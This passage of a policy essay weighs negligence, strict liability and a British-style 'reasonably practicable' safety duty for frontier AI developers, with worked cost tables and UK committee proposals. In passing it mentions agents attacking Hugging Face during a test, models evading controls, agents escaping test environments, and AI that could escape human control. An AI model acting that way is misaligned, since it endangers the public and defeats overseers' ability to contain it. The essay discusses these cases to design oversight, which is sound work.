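A Rhode Island bill, S0358, took a narrower approach. According to AI Frontiers, it would have made a developer liable for injuries to people who were not using its model if the model's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human. Even a careful developer could have been liable. The court would have presumed that the model had the state of mind the claim required, unless the developer rebutted this.

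Ramakrishnan doubts that American courts would adopt strict liability for AI without a statute. Courts reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which exclude anything in common use, and have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. He objects to a statute on the ground that developers would withhold models that do more good than harm, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

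Supporters of strict liability reply that the government could subsidise developers for that benefit. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a developer handles any particular request. If some code is useful to most people who ask for it but could also help an attacker, a subsidised developer would still save money by refusing to write it. A subsidy for each useful capability might work, but officials would need great expertise to run it.

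But Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who criticised OpenAI's support for SB 3444, argues that negligence law cannot deal with harm that no known precaution would have prevented, because a negligence claim depends on identifying a precaution the developer left out. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if a large, poorly understood risk remains. Courts can reach this conclusion. However, Ramakrishnan accepts that they sometimes dismiss such claims without a trial, and a judge might well hesitate to rule that a developer should not have released a product that millions of people use.

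### What the UK's Joint Committee asked for

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, called for an AI Bill. It said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British law deals with AI mainly when somebody uses it, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop the release if the risk is unacceptable. Developers cooperate with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily.

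The committee's main requests, including further details from Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, were:

- a duty on everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI to carry out the due diligence needed to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights, graded by their role and the gravity of the risk;
- prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
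- a ban on some uses, and on developing very powerful AI that may be able to escape human control;
- a single statutory body that could test systems, publish mandatory codes, block a launch and order a system's withdrawal; and
- statutory status for the AI Security Institute, to which developers of powerful models would have to submit new models for testing.

The due diligence duty is the closest of these to a general safety duty. It would apply to the developer as well as the hospital or employer that uses the model. But it aims only to prevent "unacceptable" risk, so a developer might have no reason to fit a cheap safeguard once the risk was acceptable, whereas the SFAIRP test would still require it. Much would also depend on who decided what was unacceptable. If the new body's codes did, the duty would have an outside standard. If the codes left the decision to developers, the duty would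 resemble ISO/IEC 42001 with penalties added.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, disagreed with witnesses who thought the law inadequate. It told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

The government had until 14 November to reply, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments. A parliamentarian has also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes as the latest of several private members' bills on controlling AI development. Such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

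### Borrowing the British workplace test

A legislature could instead require frontier developers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and could appoint a regulator to enforce that duty. HSE's guidance to its inspectors gives a good idea of how the duty would operate. In industries that must submit safety cases, HSE can reject a design before anybody builds it, ask for a different one or prevent further work.

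If several designs pass the cost test, the employer must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Suppose a developer could release a model to everyone with a filter, or only to customers it has vetted. If neither plan's cost is grossly disproportionate, it would have to choose the safer one. HSE also expects employers to assess an activity as a whole. A frontier developer would therefore have to include training and testing in its assessment, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

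The test would need changes for AI. HSE accepts that it cannot reject a design if the business could not achieve its essential purpose in any other way, although it expects such cases to be rare. In those cases, it considers only how the business can reduce the design's risks. A frontier developer could argue that building the most capable model is its essential purpose. A legislature that wanted the power to stop a model would have to add an upper limit on risk, as HSE does for workers, or a ban like the one New York dropped.

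It would also have to decide which costs count. HSE counts what a precaution costs the employer. A filter that stops criminals from finding weaknesses in software may also stop hospitals from finding weaknesses in their own systems, and that loss falls mostly on the hospitals. HSE also subtracts from a precaution's benefit any danger it moves elsewhere, as when a fan blows fumes away from workers and towards the public. That might cover patients in a hospital left open to attack, but it would not cover a delayed scientific discovery. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to other people is a good reason to count such losses, though developers could easily exaggerate them.

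### A £5 million safeguard

Suppose an AI accident could kill 1,000 people. A safeguard costing £5 million a year would halve the chance of the accident. At £2 million for each death prevented, the accident would cause £2 billion of harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must fit the safeguard if:

£5m ≤ 10 × (yearly chance ÷ 2) × £2bn

The yearly chance at which the two sides are equal is 1 in 2,000.

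| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Expected benefit | Ten times the benefit | Must the developer fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £10m | £100m | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1m | £10m | Yes, but only because of the factor |
| 1 in 2,000 | £500,000 | £5m | Borderline |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10,000 | £100,000 | No |

Only the probability differs between the rows, and nobody can yet estimate it well. A chemical company has decades of records on how often valves fail, but frontier developers have no comparable history of mass-casualty accidents, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. HSE observes that even in the industries it regulates, uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but very harmful events.

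This is a serious weakness, but it does not make the duty useless. Suppose experts disagree about whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. With a factor of 10, a safeguard of the same effectiveness would be compulsory on both estimates if it cost less than £100,000, and on neither if it cost more than £100 million. The disagreement matters only for safeguards that cost between those amounts. That is a wide range, but a court could still punish a developer for leaving out a very cheap safeguard.

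A regulator could also weight each estimate by how likely it is to be right. If it gave the pessimistic estimate a 5% chance of being right and the optimistic one 95%, the expected benefit would be £509,500. Ten times that is slightly more than £5 million, so the developer would have to fit the safeguard even though the regulator thought the pessimistic estimate was probably wrong.

Developers could fairly object that anyone with a high estimate of the risk could then force them to spend money. The regulator should therefore require evidence for the pessimistic estimate, such as tests in which a model evaded its controls. There would also be a limit to the spending. If the chance really were 1 in 100 and the developer could keep adding safeguards that each cost £5 million a year and halved it, the first five would pass the test. Together they would cost £25 million a year and reduce the chance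 to 1 in 3,200, and a sixth would then cost too much for the small reduction in risk it offered.

HSE also thinks the calculation should reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It gives no figure for this, and no court has ruled on whether employers must consider it. If a regulator doubled the value of each death for this reason, the developer would have to fit the £5 million safeguard at any chance above 1 in 4,000.

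### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence supports any probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, the outcome of the case may depend on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that has to prove the chance was above 1 in 2,000 will probably lose, and so will a developer that has to prove it was below.

The developer has the stronger claim to the test results, can pay for more research, and chose to create the risk. These are good reasons to place the burden of proof on it, as section 40 of the 1974 Act does with employers. The Future of Life Institute would go further and make the developer liable however careful it had been. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would be a compromise for civil claims, because it would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour. He also suggests a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

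The counterargument is that a developer may be unable to prove that a catastrophe is very unlikely, however hard it tries. The burden of proof would then act as a ban that no legislature had voted for. It is also harder to justify imprisoning someone for failing to prove something that nobody knows.

A legislature could reduce this problem by dividing the burden of proof. The regulator would have to prove that a real risk existed and identify a safeguard that would have reduced it. The developer would then have to prove that the safeguard's cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The developer could prove this without knowing the exact probability of harm if the safeguard was expensive enough or reduced the risk very little. The legislature could keep the ordinary criminal burden for individuals who face prison and apply the divided burden to companies.

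### Vague words and missing practices

AI Frontiers objects that phrases such as "unreasonable risk" leave developers unsure what to do, particularly when many states write their own versions. A large laboratory can pay lawyers to interpret them, but a small one may not be able to. British employers have had a similarly open duty for half a century. They usually manage because HSE has told them what good practice is for ordinary hazards, whereas AI developers have far less settled practice to follow.

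Choi sees some reason to expect agreement, because commercial developers mostly use similar methods and few organisations have the skill and money to build the most capable models. He also notes that American bodies have begun to list the worst practices in cybersecurity, and proposes doing the same for AI. Long before experts agree on the best way to isolate tests of a model's hacking skills, they could agree that nobody should run them on a network with an unmonitored route to the internet. A regulator could start with such a list and add to it after each incident.

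Courts may also judge developers with hindsight. After an accident has killed 1,000 people, a jury may find it hard to believe that the chance was ever 1 in 100,000. It helps to limit the inquiry to what the developer knew or should have known beforehand, and to have a dated record of the risk estimates and rejected precautions. Enforcement before an accident helps more, because the inspector, like the developer, doesn't yet know whether one will happen.

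### Harm that no company can pay for

A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit weakens as the possible disaster grows. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of damage, and it can choose between three levels of safety. The second-to-last column multiplies the chance of an accident by the total damage, and the last column multiplies it by the most the developer could lose.

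| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

The comprehensive measures are clearly best for the public. Under strict liability, however, the developer does best with the basic measures. Including expected losses, these cost it $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced measures and $205 million for the comprehensive ones.

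Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives developers a better incentive than strict liability here, because a careful developer may escape liability altogether. The company's lawyers can tell its managers that better precautions might save the business, which they could not say under strict liability. His figures support this only in part. If a jury would accept the advanced measures as reasonable, the developer should buy them, because they cost $50 million and it would otherwise expect to pay $60 million. But under Hand's formula the jury should demand the comprehensive measures, which cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. Complying would cost the developer $200 million, so it would still do better to buy the basic measures and risk bankruptcy. The threat of damages alone would not persuade it to comply, though concern for its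 reputation might.

Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers would have their own reasons to inspect developers. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not require insurance, even though it finds that victims and downstream businesses could not absorb or insure against these harms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a partial solution for American nuclear power. It caps liability for a radiation accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that this gets money to victims quickly but does not limit the actual damage. They suggest that a federal body could certify frontier developers' safety practices and that certified developers could receive a similar cap. Limiting liability in exchange for certification would be a poor trade if the body only checked whether developers followed their own limits.

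A regulator has an easier task than a court because it can demand the comprehensive measures before anything goes wrong. Its penalty only has to exceed what the developer would save by omitting them, which is at most $200 million, rather than match $200 billion of damage. A company with $5 billion can pay a penalty slightly above $200 million, but the regulator has to find out that the measures are missing.

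### Waiting for an injury

No one can sue for negligence until someone is hurt. Choi compares this to a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can issue a ticket, but no one can sue. After a catastrophe, a lawsuit comes far too late, and paying the survivors will not undo the harm. Strict liability has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let an attorney general ask for an injunction, but the main duty it imposes is to pay for harm that has already happened.

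A duty modelled on the 1974 Act would apply as soon as a developer exposed people to risk. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits, but he also concludes that AI urgently needs regulation by government bodies or credibly neutral experts before harm occurs.

Such a regulator would need enough expertise to do the job. AI Frontiers doubts that state attorneys general and judges have it, and notes a shortage of qualified independent auditors. It also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their models safer. The Longford explosion shows that this risk is realistic.

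Britain has a similar difficulty. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that MPs heard in February 2026 that regulators needed more money and closer cooperation, and that new powers alone would not be enough.

The Joint Committee proposes a single body, with the AI Security Institute testing powerful models under statutory powers. Ludlam and colleagues reply that one regulator may not understand how AI works in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. This is a good objection to making it supervise every hospital and law firm, but a much weaker one to a specialist regulator for the handful of companies that build frontier models, because their gravest risks are similar. Placing part of the burden of proof on the developer would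 also help, since its own engineers would have to explain why a safeguard was not worth having.

### Would developers stop looking for danger?

Developers may investigate less if what they find can be used against them, and Ramakrishnan does not think better liability rules can solve this problem.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and found that thorough records of how a company governs risk can reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This should encourage companies that act on what they learn, but it offers little to a company that has found a danger and doesn't want to pay to remove it.

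Strict liability removes part of the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer would pay the same damages whether or not it knew of the danger. It would still have a reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm. A regulator can address the problem more directly by requiring tests, inspecting the results and treating a failure to investigate as a breach. It could also promise not to penalise developers for dangers they reported promptly and fixed.

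Regulation does not always stop people from ignoring safety problems. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though the formal procedures were in order. An AI regulator that examined only documents could repeat that mistake.

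### Do general duties prevent harm?

Accidents at work killed 651 employees in Great Britain in 1974, the year of the Health and Safety at Work Act. In the year to March 2025 they killed 124 workers, counting the self-employed. Supporters of general duties can cite this fall as a success for the Act, and the figures are at least consistent with that.

The fall in workplace deaths since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 proves little about its cause. Deaths were already falling before the Act. Since then, Britain has closed nearly all its coal mines and much of its heavy industry, and far more people work in offices and shops. Machines have taken over dangerous tasks, and surgeons can save people who would once have died of their injuries. There is no otherwise identical country that kept the old laws to compare Britain with. The Act also created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE)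 and gave inspectors new powers, so the effect of its general duties is hard to isolate.

The evidence on inspections is much better. California's safety regulator had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspection reduced employment, sales or a firm's chance of survival.

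Random selection rules out the possibility that inspectors happened to visit workplaces that were already improving. But both groups had the same legal duties, so the study measures the effect of enforcing the law, not of having a general duty. California's inspectors also enforce many detailed rules. The injuries were mostly ordinary, so the results cannot show whether an inspector would notice a rare fault like the one at Longford.

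The study is still the best reason to doubt that an unenforced AI duty would achieve much. Frontier developers should be easier to inspect in one respect, because a regulator could visit all of them and keep staff there permanently. But it would be harder to learn whether the inspections worked, because there are too few companies, and catastrophes are too rare, for researchers to repeat the Californian comparison. They would have to count smaller failures, such as agents escaping a test environment or outside testers defeating safeguards, and rely on developers to report them honestly.
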